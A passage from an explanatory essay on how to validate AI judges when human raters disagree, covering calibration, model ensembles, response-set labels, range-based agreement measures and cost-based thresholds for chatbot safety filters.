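Chen and colleagues also had to deal with small panels. Before each update, their method searches near the panel's shares for the distribution that the judge's current prediction fits worst, then trains the judge on it. This adds weight to verdicts that the judge underrates, so the judge can't just memorise the chance results of a five-person panel. The search goes no further than 0.25 from the panel's shares, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. On the example reply, the shares from five raters typically differ from the true shares by 0.34 on the same measure,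 so the search would often fail to reach the true shares on items this divided.

They trained on MNLI, SNLI (which resembles MNLI), MT-Bench and SummEval (news summaries rated from 1 to 5), and tested on held-out items from each. The table shows the KL divergence for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

| Dataset | Untrained | Trained on hard labels | Trained on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
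| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Training on shares instead of hard labels changed accuracy on the majority label by less than one point, so a judge can learn to report the minority without getting worse at identifying the majority. Untrained GPT-4o had a KL divergence between 1.16 and 2.82, far worse than the small trained model.

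The results are less conclusive about whether the judge learned which items divide people. An untrained model that gives minority verdicts almost no probability has a very high KL, and softening all its predictions by the same amount would lower it a great deal. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with this simpler fix.

The results for MT-Bench also suggest caution. Some of its comparisons have only one human rating, so their "shares" are just hard labels. Training on shares without the search for worst-fitting distributions gave a KL of 0.831, almost the same as training on hard labels (0.833). Adding the search lowered the KL to 0.675. The search stops the judge from being too certain, but it adds no information about how many people would have disagreed.

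### Why a better average is not a human-like spread

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested a way to use token probabilities that requires no training. They asked judges to pick the better of two answers, often by scoring both from 1 to 9. Most evaluators take the most probable score (the mode), but Wang and colleagues averaged the scores, weighted by their probabilities. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

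These experiments mostly did not test whether the judge's probabilities reflect the spread of human opinion. RewardBench, one of the two datasets, marks one answer in each pair as the better one. For accuracy on MT-Bench, the researchers used only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous, so there was no spread for the judge to match.

The mean beats the mode mostly by breaking ties. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. Both modes are 7, but the mean favours A, by 7.4 to 7.1. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately without reasoning first, its modes tied on 17% of pairs, each of which counted as half right. The mean picked the right answer in 72% of these pairs, which adds 3.7 points of accuracy (0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50)) of the total gain of 4.0. By the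 same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained by Llama-3.1-8B. The judge's distributions can provide this benefit even if they only slightly favour the better answer.

One of their results does bear on disagreement. They compared the judge's preference with the average human preference on all 1,814 MT-Bench pairs. Using the mean instead of the mode reduced GPT-4o's squared error from 0.145 to 0.097. However, the mode can only be a win, a loss or a tie, so almost any sensible graded answer would have an advantage over it when people are split.

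Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning first narrows the judge's distribution. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores fell from 0.116 to 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the narrower distributions often made the mean less accurate. This is compatible with the finding that chat models predict disagreement better when they reason first, because the two studies read the answer differently. Wang and colleagues used the probability the model gave each score, and once a model has argued for a score of 7, the probability of other scores drops. A model asked to state a percentage can use its reasoning to list why people might disagree.

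### Can several models stand in for a panel?

If one model can't reproduce the spread of opinion, perhaps several can. Models from different companies might disagree with one another as people do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI datasets. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 annotators, and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

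k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the MNLI items φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. The figures for the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and reasoning first made the errors more alike.

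Shared difficulty explains some of this, because people also depart from the majority more often on hard items. But ten simulated annotators, drawn from the human labels, were worth 5.79 votes by the same formula. The models also made many of the same errors on items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the shared errors.

Kohli also compared the nine models' votes with the human shares. The average total variation distance was 0.19 on the third of items that divided people least and 0.35 on the third that divided them most. Kohli takes this as a sign that the models converge on one verdict when people split, but some of the increase would occur with any nine voters. The votes of nine randomly chosen people would differ from the human shares by 0.18 on average for the 55/30/15 reply, and by zero on an item where everyone agrees.

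Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, allow for this by comparing the models with randomly chosen people. The expected squared error of a panel of m random people is (1 − Σ p_k²) / m, or 0.585 / m for the example reply. The researchers measured the squared error of 32 models' votes and calculated how many random people would have the same expected error.

| ChaosNLI dataset | 32 models are worth | Projected limit for any number of similar models |
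|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 people | 2.4 people |
| SNLI | 3.8 people | 4.0 people |
| AlphaNLI | 3.4 people | 3.7 people |

Adding more models barely helps, because averaging removes only the deviations that the models don't share. By this measure, 32 models are still about as informative on a single item as the three-person panels in many validation studies. But a small human panel errs in different directions on different items, so its errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset. A bias that most of the models share remains, however many items they rate.

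Choosing models for their variety can help a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two with less accurate models that made different errors. This slightly raised the group's accuracy and brought its votes closer to the human vote shares in all eight cases.

Both studies rely mainly on language inference, where values matter little. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,182 chatbot answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five models. The task quality rubric had verifiable criteria, while the researchers classed the other two as subjective. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

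| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the subjective rubrics, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The models mainly shared a standard of their own, though an evaluator who didn't compare their verdicts with people's could easily conclude that they had reproduced the human one.

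Mukherjee and colleagues express each correlation as an angle between two lists of scores, where 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means none. They compared one person's scores and the models' scores with the average of the other two people's scores. On linguistic acceptability, the person was 64.4° from this average and a single model was 75.4° from it. Averaging all five models reduced the angle to 67.6°, and they project a limit of 66.5° however many similar models are added. On hallucinations, the projected limit is less than one degree worse than the person's angle, a gap too small to show which is better because the projection comes from only five models. On task quality, averaging just two models gave a smaller angle than the person's.

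This test favors the models, since it compares the average of many models with one person. It also measures whether models rank answers as people do, not whether they reproduce the human split on any particular answer. Still, if models share a standard that differs from people's, their votes would probably match that split only by accident.

Other studies, however, have found that model disagreement partly tracks human disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree more on the political texts that divide human coders. Kohli found a rank correlation of 0.30 between the entropy of the nine models' votes and the entropy of the human labels. When the models were unanimous, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one dissented. Zheng and colleagues, who studied the legal philosophy in Supreme Court opinions, found that models were uncertain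 on the same kinds of question as the human annotators. When a model and an annotator disagreed, the model had usually answered "hard to say" while the annotator had picked a side. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a recent study by Kulmizev and colleagues that found partial alignment between human and model disagreement, and differences between models.

These findings support using disagreement between models as a rough signal that an item needs more human raters, but not using the split in the models' votes to estimate the split among humans. A correlation of 0.30 leaves most of the variation in human disagreement unexplained, and it would be the same even if the models always understated the size of the minority by half.

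### Is the judge unsure, or are people divided?

A judge that reports 34/33/33 may have good grounds to predict that people are evenly divided, or it may have no information about what they think. The report alone doesn't show whether the even split reflects disagreement among people or the judge's own uncertainty.

Evaluators often check a model's probabilities by measuring *calibration*. A well-calibrated classifier is right, for example, on 70% of the items where it is 70% confident. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) object to using the human majority to decide what is "right" in this test. Suppose the population splits 55/30/15 on every item, with 55% choosing "acceptable". A judge that reports this split matches the majority every time, so the test marks it as badly underconfident, and it would have to report 100% to pass. Baan and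 colleagues demonstrate the problem on ChaosNLI and propose comparing the model with people on each item instead, using the frequency of each label, the order of the labels and the entropy.

Lail tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. His method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human ratings, and learns that number from items people have already rated. If a prediction of 55/30/15 counts as five ratings, and five real raters split 2/1/2, the combined estimate is 47.5/25/27.5. Further ratings make the estimate more certain without reducing the disagreement in the population. On ChaosNLI, the fitted value was about five ratings per prediction, somewhat more than the rough estimate of three based on the model's average error.

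Lail first tested the approach on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true probabilities were known exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls of each die from a written description. Lail's estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the die's results were spread, so the method did distinguish the judge's ignorance from the die's randomness.

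The model's stated confidence was useless for judging how accurate its predictions were. When the description contained no information about a die's bias, its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the description was so detailed that the model's predictions were almost exact, its confidence was 15. On ChaosNLI it was about 90, despite errors well above sampling noise.

Lail wanted a way to choose which items to send to human experts. On ChaosNLI, choosing by the judge's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty, which mixes ignorance with disagreement. But this was one of several comparisons, and the one he had planned in advance was inconclusive. Simply choosing the items with the fewest human ratings also worked about as well as using estimated ignorance. Lail works for Composo AI, which has a commercial interest in AI evaluation, though he reports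 these limits openly.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat a judge's confidence or token probabilities as a measure of public disagreement. Evaluators can still aim for a judge that matches the distribution of human verdicts, because they can ask it to predict those verdicts and check its predictions against items with many raters. Without such items, they can't interpret a prediction that is spread evenly across the possible verdicts.

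### Copying noise and prejudice

A judge that matches the raw ratings perfectly also reproduces careless clicks, which can make a minority view look more common than it is. Ni and colleagues reduced this risk by requiring at least two dissenters for every contested item, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake than one person is to make it alone. This rule also removed items on which a single dissenter had a good reason to disagree.

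Lail notes that one rating per person isn't enough to separate differences between people from each person's own inconsistency. He argues that his method doesn't need to separate them, because neither shrinks as more ratings come in. That is reasonable for predicting the next rating, but supporting a claim that 15% of *people* find the reply unacceptable would require some raters to judge the same items twice.

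Prejudice is harder to deal with, because a prejudiced rater may give the same verdict every time. Suppose 20% of raters call harmless comments toxic when they are written in a certain dialect, but would accept the same comments in standard English. A judge that reports 20% describes the raters accurately, and a platform may want to know the figure. The harm comes from how the platform uses it. If the platform draws each verdict at random from the reported shares, it will remove about one in five of these comments, whereas a majority rule would leave them all up.

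The majority rule doesn't protect against the prejudice if 60% of the raters hold it, because every such comment would then be removed. The shares would at least show that 40% of raters disagreed with removal. Neither target separates prejudiced verdicts from well-founded ones. A platform that doesn't accept dialect as a reason for removal has to enforce that through its instructions to raters or its rules for acting on the shares.

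## What counts as falling within the range of human views?

The range target is less demanding than the other three because the judge only has to give a verdict that people hold or accept as reasonable, whether or not most of them share it.

Evaluators can define the range of human views in different ways, and the same judge can fall within it under one definition but not another. They may count a verdict as in range if at least one rater on the panel gave it, or only if enough raters accept it as reasonable, including raters who would have chosen a different verdict. Some researchers check whether the judge's overall agreement with people, rather than any single verdict, falls within the range of agreement between pairs of people.

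### A verdict that somebody gave

The easiest test is to look for the judge's verdict among the panel's, but the result depends heavily on the size of the panel. If a share p of the population gives a verdict, at least one of n random raters gives it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the example reply. The last row shows how often a judge would pass if it ignored the reply and picked one of the three verdicts at random.

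| Judge's verdict | 3 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" (55% of the population) | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| "Borderline" (30%) | 66% | 97% | over 99% |
| "Unacceptable" (15%) | 39% | 80% | 96% |
| Picked at random | 65% | 92% | 99% |

A judge that calls the reply unacceptable usually fails with three raters and nearly always passes with twenty, although neither the judge nor the population has changed. Adding raters, which normally makes a test more informative, makes this one easier, until a judge that never reads the reply passes almost every time. Accidental ratings add to the problem. If 2% of ratings are accidental clicks on "unacceptable", a panel of 100 will contain at least one 87% of the time, even for a reply nobody finds unacceptable.

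Requiring a minimum share of support fixes this in principle. If a verdict needs the support of 20% of the population, "unacceptable" is out of range however many raters the evaluator recruits. But the evaluator has to estimate that support from the panel, and small panels give poor estimates. With three raters, a single vote is a third of the panel, so "unacceptable" passes 39% of the time. It passes 46% of the time with ten raters, 35% with twenty and about 11% with 100.

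Someone also has to choose the minimum share of raters who must hold a view for it to count, and the ratings don't determine what that share should be. A low minimum includes small groups with good reasons for their view, but it also includes prejudiced and careless ratings. On a yes-or-no question, only the majority answer can meet a minimum above 50%, so the range target becomes the same as the majority target.

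### Verdicts that raters would accept

Vote counts can also understate how many people would accept a verdict, because a rater who finds two options reasonable may tick only one. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking each rater for a *response set*, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

Suppose 100 people rate the example reply. Of the 55 who say "acceptable", 30 would also accept "borderline". Of the 30 who say "borderline", 10 would also accept "acceptable". Of the 15 who say "unacceptable", 10 would also accept "borderline".

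| Verdict | Raters who pick it under forced choice | Raters who find it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | 55 | 65 |
| "Borderline" | 30 | 70 |
| "Unacceptable" | 15 | 15 |

"Borderline" is now the most widely accepted verdict, although "acceptable" gets nearly twice as many votes. A developer who wants the fewest people to object to the judge's verdict would prefer "borderline", and could not have learned this from the votes.

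The result depends on what raters take "reasonable" to mean. Some may mark an option only if they could have chosen it themselves, while others mark anything a sensible person might say. Two panels with the same opinions could therefore produce ranges of very different widths. If everybody marks everything, every judge passes. In the code repository for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, the reply to a similar worry is that forcing raters to choose only hides the uncertainty. That is true, but a test that every judge passes still can't distinguish good judges from bad ones.

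A better rating form can sometimes avoid the problem. The response set for a yes-or-no question can be yes alone, no alone, or both. If the form adds "maybe" and tells raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, each response set has its own option, so a forced choice loses no information. Guerdan and colleagues call such a task *fully specified* and recommend designing tasks this way whenever possible. The instruction matters as much as the extra option, because raters might otherwise use "maybe" to mean that they don't know.

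### What a forced choice loses

Guerdan and colleagues model two steps between a rater's opinion and the box that the rater ticks. They start with the rater's *stable response set*, the options that he or she would consistently endorse when working carefully. A lapse in attention may make the rater overlook one of these options or mark one that doesn't belong, which gives the *observed* response set. If the form allows only one answer, the rater then picks an option from the observed set. In matrix form,

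o = F E θ*

Here θ* lists the share of the population with each stable response set. The matrix E holds the probabilities that errors turn one response set into another, and F holds the probabilities of picking each option from each set. The vector o lists the shares that a forced-choice panel reports.

An evaluator can't recover θ* from o alone, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose raters must label each of two comments "toxic" or "not toxic", and those who find both labels reasonable for a comment toss a coin.

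| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "toxic" reasonable | 60% | 30% |
| Find only "not toxic" reasonable | 40% | 10% |
| Find both reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| Say "toxic" under forced choice | 60% | 60% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable, alone or with "not toxic" | 60% | 90% |

People hold firm and opposite views on the first comment, while most could accept either verdict on the second. Forced choice splits the raters 60/40 on both, and no number of additional raters would reveal the difference. Soft labels don't help, because they record the same split.

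The vote does set a lower limit. If nobody makes a mistake, everyone who says "toxic" also finds "toxic" reasonable, so the share who find it reasonable lies between 60% and 100%. To narrow this down, the evaluator needs to know how many of the people who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues call this probability β. If o is the share who say "toxic", the share who find it reasonable is

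s = o + β(1 − o)

β is 0 for the first comment. For the second, 40 of every 100 raters say "not toxic", and 30 of those 40 would have accepted either answer, so β is 0.75.

Response sets capture information that a forced choice hides, but they can still contain careless errors. Suppose a fifth of the people who would accept either verdict on the second comment overlook "toxic", and another fifth overlook "not toxic". The forced-choice split stays at 60/40, but the share who mark "toxic" as reasonable falls from 90% to 78%. According to the code repository, hastily collected response sets still rank judges reliably, because the errors affect only the human side of the comparison. A claim that a judge stays in range on 95% of items would need more careful ratings, and the repository recommends attention checks for such measurements.

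Under the model, all raters of an item have the same error rates and choose between reasonable options in the same way. This is a strong assumption for toxicity, because people who have often been the target of abuse may choose "toxic" when unsure, where others would choose "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may not be so uniform.

It is also unclear whether response sets take raters more time. According to the repository, they may save effort on simple questions, because raters no longer have to struggle to pick a single answer, but take more effort when there are many options.

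### From response sets to a score

A *soft response-set label* records the share of raters who find each option reasonable. For the example reply it is (0.65, 0.70, 0.15), which adds up to more than 1 because raters can mark several options. A *hard response-set label* records only whether each option counts as reasonable. With a cut-off of 50%, the reply's hard label is (1, 1, 0), so a judge may say "acceptable" or "borderline" but not "unacceptable".

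The hard label fits the range target most closely. Guerdan and colleagues include a metric for such labels, called Coverage, in their comparison, but they recommend mean squared error (MSE) instead. The evaluator asks the judge for a response set several times and records the share of runs in which it marks each option. MSE here is the sum of the squared differences between the judge's shares and the raters' shares, averaged over items.

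A judge that marks the three verdicts in 60%, 80% and 10% of its runs has an error of 0.015 on the example reply. A judge that always marks only "acceptable" has an error of 0.635. The second judge's verdict is in range, but it never marks "borderline", which most people would also accept. The recommended measure is therefore closer to the distribution target than to the range target, except that the judge has to reproduce what people *accept* instead of what they pick. Evidence that this measure works does not show that a judge should be free to give any verdict in the range.

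### Does the form of the question change which judge wins?

Guerdan and colleagues tested their approach on two uses of a judge. One is content filtering, where the judge decides which outputs of another AI system to allow and which to suppress. For example, an output counts as toxic if the share of response sets containing "toxic" is at least τ. The researchers apply this rule to people's response sets and to the judge's, and report how often the two decisions match.

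In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates how common a property is. If 20 outputs in 100 count as toxic under people's response sets and 12 do under the judge's, the judge's bias is −0.08. A judge with no bias can still be a poor filter if it flags the right number of outputs but the wrong ones.

A forced-choice test can lead to choosing the wrong judge for either use when people and judges choose differently between labels they both consider reasonable. Suppose 20% of people think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for a comment, 40% think "not toxic" is the only reasonable label, and the other 40% accept both but say "not toxic" when they have to choose. The filter suppresses the comment if at least half of the response sets contain "toxic".

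| | Says "toxic" under forced choice | Finds "toxic" reasonable | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% | suppress |
| Judge A | 60% | 60% | suppress |
| Judge B | 20% | 20% | allow |

Judge B matches people's forced choices perfectly but makes the opposite decision. Judge A has the same response sets as people but outputs "toxic" when it accepts both answers, so it looks much worse in a forced-choice test.

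The researchers checked how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as the fluency of summaries, factual consistency and toxicity. In the set-up described in their August 2025 preprint, eight commercial models acted as judges. Each judge rated each item ten times as a forced choice and ten times with response sets, so the researchers could measure how it settled doubtful cases. The judges differed widely. On the fluency of summaries, for instance, estimates of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53.

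The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They tried values of β across the range they had found among the judges. For each value, they picked the judge that scored best on each agreement metric and measured how much worse it did at filtering or prevalence estimation than the best judge for that task.

Metrics that compare single verdicts, such as the raw match rate and Cohen's kappa, picked poor judges even when β was small. The KL divergence from the human shares to the judge's did best among the forced-choice metrics and performed nearly as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The response-set measure picked better judges than every alternative at every value of β.

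The effect of the metric used to choose a judge varied a lot by task. On SNLI, a language inference dataset, the judge with the best Cohen's kappa was also best at estimating prevalence. On the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the judge's shares to the human ones. Choosing it on that basis would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

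An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested five models on one dataset of online comments and found that standard validation could pick a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by the researchers' approach. The final version covers 11 tasks and nine models and reports a largest gap of 31%. Both figures are worst cases, and a typical team would probably see a smaller gap.

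These results show that judges settle doubtful cases in different ways, because the researchers observed the judges answering in both formats. They are weaker evidence about people, whose response sets the researchers calculated with a formula. Guerdan and colleagues used the same β for every item in a task, so with β at 0.3, a friendly comment that nobody calls toxic still gets a response-set share of 30% for "toxic". But people probably accept both answers more often on doubtful comments than on obvious ones.

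A fixed β also means that the simulated response sets add little to the human vote on a yes-or-no task. They mainly lower the cut-off. When β is 0.3, asking whether half the population finds "toxic" reasonable is the same as asking whether 29% would say "toxic" under forced choice:

(τ − β) / (1 − β) = (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.29

This may explain why a small amount of extra data was enough. The researchers used 100 ratings in both formats to estimate the link between the formats, and the judges they picked this way were almost as good as those they picked with complete response sets. On a yes-or-no task, that sample only has to estimate one number. If β changes from item to item, 100 ratings would give its average, which could be wrong for the comments where β matters most.

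The comparison also favours the response-set measure by design, because the researchers define good filtering and prevalence estimates in terms of response sets. That definition is open to dispute. In the example with judges A and B, 60% of people find "toxic" reasonable but 80% find "not toxic" reasonable, so a platform could sensibly leave the comment up. The platform can use response sets to see how many people would accept each decision, but it still has to choose which option to test and how much support to require.

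Even with these limits, the practical advice is mostly sound. A team with forced-choice data can collect a small sample in both formats and see how often its raters would have accepted another answer. If this is rare, forcing a choice loses little information. If the team can't collect more ratings, the preprint recommends the KL divergence from the human shares to the judge's, while the code repository recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both measures at least take into account the full split of human answers.

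### Agreement within the range of human pairs

Many validation studies use a looser idea of range and never look at individual verdicts. A recent example comes from SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems in which language models try to discover scientific laws. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used AI judges to check whether a proposed equation meets scientific requirements, grade how much of a hidden equation a model has recovered, and decide whether a model can reproduce a published formula from memory.

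Five experts labelled a sample of 135 items per judge, and the researchers compared each judge with the experts' majority. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for scientific requirements, 0.84 for hidden equations and 0.77 for memory. The figure for hidden equations uses quadratic weights, so an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. All three figures fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts on the same task.

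This is decent evidence that the judges are usable, since most of these questions have fairly definite answers. But it is weaker than it sounds, because the judges had the advantage of being compared with a majority, while the experts' range came from pairs of individuals. The sample of 135 items also leaves some uncertainty. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a kappa of 0.82 from that many items has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.92.

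The range between the lowest and the highest pair is also a generous standard, because one careless expert can widen it. Suppose four experts agree with one another at a kappa of 0.85, and a fifth agrees with each of them at only 0.50. A judge with a kappa of 0.55 is then in range, although six of the ten human pairs agree at 0.85. Adding experts can widen the range but never narrow it, just as adding raters makes it easier to find someone who gave the judge's verdict. An average over all the pairs would not have this problem.

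An overall kappa doesn't measure whether any particular verdict was reasonable. Suppose a judge matches the majority of five experts on 90 of 100 yes-or-no items, and the majority answered yes on half of the items. The judge's kappa is about 0.80. The ten mismatches could all be items on which two of the experts sided with the judge, or items on which all five disagreed with it. Kappa is the same in both cases, but in the second the judge gave ten verdicts that no expert had given.

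Evaluators can catch this by separately counting how often the judge contradicts a unanimous panel, as Elangovan and colleagues did. If a judge is above the top of the human range, evaluators can use the equivalence tests on mixed panels.

### In range on every item, but always on the same side

The range target works best when several verdicts are defensible. If raters split over frank advice on a risky diet because they hold different values, it seems wrong to penalize a judge for siding with a 40% minority. The majority target would do so, and the random-rater target would too, though less heavily.

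However, a judge can misuse this freedom by always taking the same side. A chatbot's answer may set out several views, but a judge limited to one verdict has to choose a side on each item, and the range target doesn't require it to vary its choice.

Suppose a judge checks 100 chatbot replies about politics for bias, and half lean left and half lean right. On every reply, 40% of raters say "biased" and 60% say "fair", so both verdicts are in range as long as the minimum share of raters required is no more than 40%. The judge calls 40 of the right-leaning replies biased and none of the left-leaning ones.

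| Share called biased | 50 left-leaning replies | 50 right-leaning replies | All 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the average rater | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| By the judge | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The judge is in range on every reply. Over the whole set, it labels as many replies biased as the average rater does. It agrees with a random rater 52% of the time, as often as two random raters agree with each other. Yet a developer who used it to compare two chatbots would conclude that the one with more right-leaning replies was more biased, even though the raters saw no difference.

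To catch this, the evaluator has to sort the items by the feature that might sway the judge and compare the gaps between judge and raters:

lean = (J_right − H_right) − (J_left − H_left)

J is the share of replies that the judge calls biased, and H is the average share of raters who do. Here the lean is (0.80 − 0.40) − (0 − 0.40), or 0.80. The lean is zero for a judge that always gives the majority verdict. That judge never says "biased", so it ignores the 40% who object, but does so equally on both sides. If raters call right-leaning replies biased more often, the formula subtracts that difference and leaves only what the judge adds.

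The test needs a fair number of items. With 50 replies on each side, a judge that drew its verdicts like a random rater, with no lean, could easily show a gap of up to 20 points in either direction by chance. With 500 on each side, the gap would rarely exceed 6 points. Guerdan and colleagues' measure of bias in prevalence estimates could serve the same purpose if the evaluator calculated it separately for each side.

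Evaluators can only find the leans they think to look for. Obvious features to check include political side, the length of a reply, its dialect and the company whose model wrote it. A judge could show no lean on any of these and still favour one side on some feature that nobody has recorded. Anyone who lets a judge choose among reasonable verdicts therefore needs to keep its verdicts and details of the items it judged, so that others can test for a lean later.

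## Which target fits a safety filter?

A safety filter decides whether a chatbot's reply reaches the user. It can make two mistakes: a wrong block, which withholds a reply the user would have found acceptable, and a miss, which shows a reply the user finds unacceptable. Developers rarely think these are equally bad, so the panel's most common verdict is a poor guide to what the filter should do.

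### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the share of raters who find a reply unacceptable, c the cost of a wrong block and m the cost of a miss. If the filter passes the reply, the expected cost for a randomly drawn user is p × m. If it blocks the reply, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c. Blocking is cheaper when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m)

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on fairness in classification, adapts this rule from Elkan's 2001 work on classification when some errors are worse than others. In its example, a miss is three times as bad as a wrong block, so the threshold is one quarter. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, and the filter follows the majority. A developer who uses majority voting therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a miss is no worse than a wrong block.

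The table applies the rule to the 55/30/15 reply. It counts only the 15% who say "unacceptable" as objecting, and gives the severity of errors as an equivalent number of wrong blocks.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.15 | 0.85 | pass |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.85 | pass |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.50 | 0.85 | block |

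The decision depends as much on how the filter counts the 30% who say "borderline" as on how harmful a miss is relative to a wrongful block. If each of them counts as half an objection, p is 0.30 and the filter blocks the reply even when a miss is only five times as harmful.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, applies the same rule to online comments and points out that when raters disagree because their values differ, the expected costs describe how the rater population fares on average. If half the raters call a comment toxic for that reason, there isn't a 50% chance that removing it is objectively wrong. The focus on the population average is close to Resnick and colleagues' utilitarian argument for the random-rater target, except that the two kinds of error now have different weights.

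### What the judge has to get right

Of the four targets, the distribution target comes closest to what a safety filter needs, but most of the distribution is irrelevant because the judge only has to put the share of objectors on the correct side of the threshold. Suppose one judge reports 35/50/15 for the example reply and another reports 58/34/8. The second is much closer to the true split, with a total variation distance of 0.07 rather than 0.20. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the first judge correctly blocks the reply and the second lets it through.

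An error in the judge's estimate of how many raters reject a reply does no harm if the estimate is on the same side of the threshold as the true share. With a threshold of 0.167, the filter blocks the reply whether the judge reports 30% or 60%. When an error flips the decision, the added loss is (c + m) times the distance between the true share and the threshold. If a miss is as bad as five wrong blocks, passing a reply that 20% of raters reject adds only 0.2, while passing one that 60% reject adds 2.6. A filter can therefore tolerate quite a few mistakes on close cases but very few on replies that most raters reject.

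A judge's raw probabilities are not a safe substitute for this share. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. When the model gave a comment in a natural sample a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. Recalibrating the model against human ratings reduced its average calibration error from 0.33 to 0.13, which is still large next to a threshold of 0.167.

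Small human panels also have trouble with low thresholds. With five raters, a single objection is already 20%, so at a threshold of 0.167 one objection is enough to block a reply. Such a panel would block the example reply 56% of the time, although the reply should pass if a miss counts as five times as bad as a wrong block. A judge that has learned from many rated items could estimate the share of people who would object more finely than the panel can.

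### Majority, veto or minimum share?

Guerdan and colleagues' filter also used a cut-off on the share of raters, but they took the cut-off as given. A developer who doesn't want to derive the cut-off from costs could follow the majority, let any rater veto a reply, or check the share within each group of raters. The table compares these rules on four replies. It assumes the shares are known exactly, except under the veto, where 20 random raters see each reply.

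| Who finds the reply unacceptable | Majority | Veto by any of 20 raters | Over 16.7% of all raters | Over 16.7% of any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of every group | pass | blocked 33% of the time | pass | pass |
| 30% of every group | pass | blocked over 99% of the time | block | block |
| 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of raters, and 2% of the rest | pass | blocked 87% of the time | pass | block |
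| 60% of every group | block | blocked over 99% of the time | block | block |

Majority voting passes the reply that 30% of people find unacceptable. That is hard to defend if the reply might seriously hurt them.

The veto goes to the other extreme by setting the threshold at zero. The threshold c / (c + m) only reaches zero if a miss is infinitely bad, and hardly anyone believes that about a rude joke. If the 2% who object to the first reply clicked the wrong button, the veto blocks a harmless reply a third of the time, and recruiting more raters raises that rate. A lone objector is still worth listening to, because one rater in twenty may be a pharmacist who recognises that a dose is lethal. But the developer can have a specialist check the dose, which is better than blocking every reply that somebody dislikes.

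A minimum share derived from how bad each kind of error is avoids both extremes, but it depends only on how many raters object, not on how badly the reply affects them. Lowering the threshold below a majority to protect people from harm also makes it easier for prejudiced minorities to silence others. If a fifth of raters object to a dialect, for example, a threshold of 0.167 removes every harmless comment written in it.

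The third reply in the table illustrates the usual argument for setting thresholds by group. Only 9.8% of all raters object, so the filter passes the reply, although most raters in one group find it unacceptable. How often this happens depends on how much groups actually differ in their views of safety.

### Who disagrees about safety?

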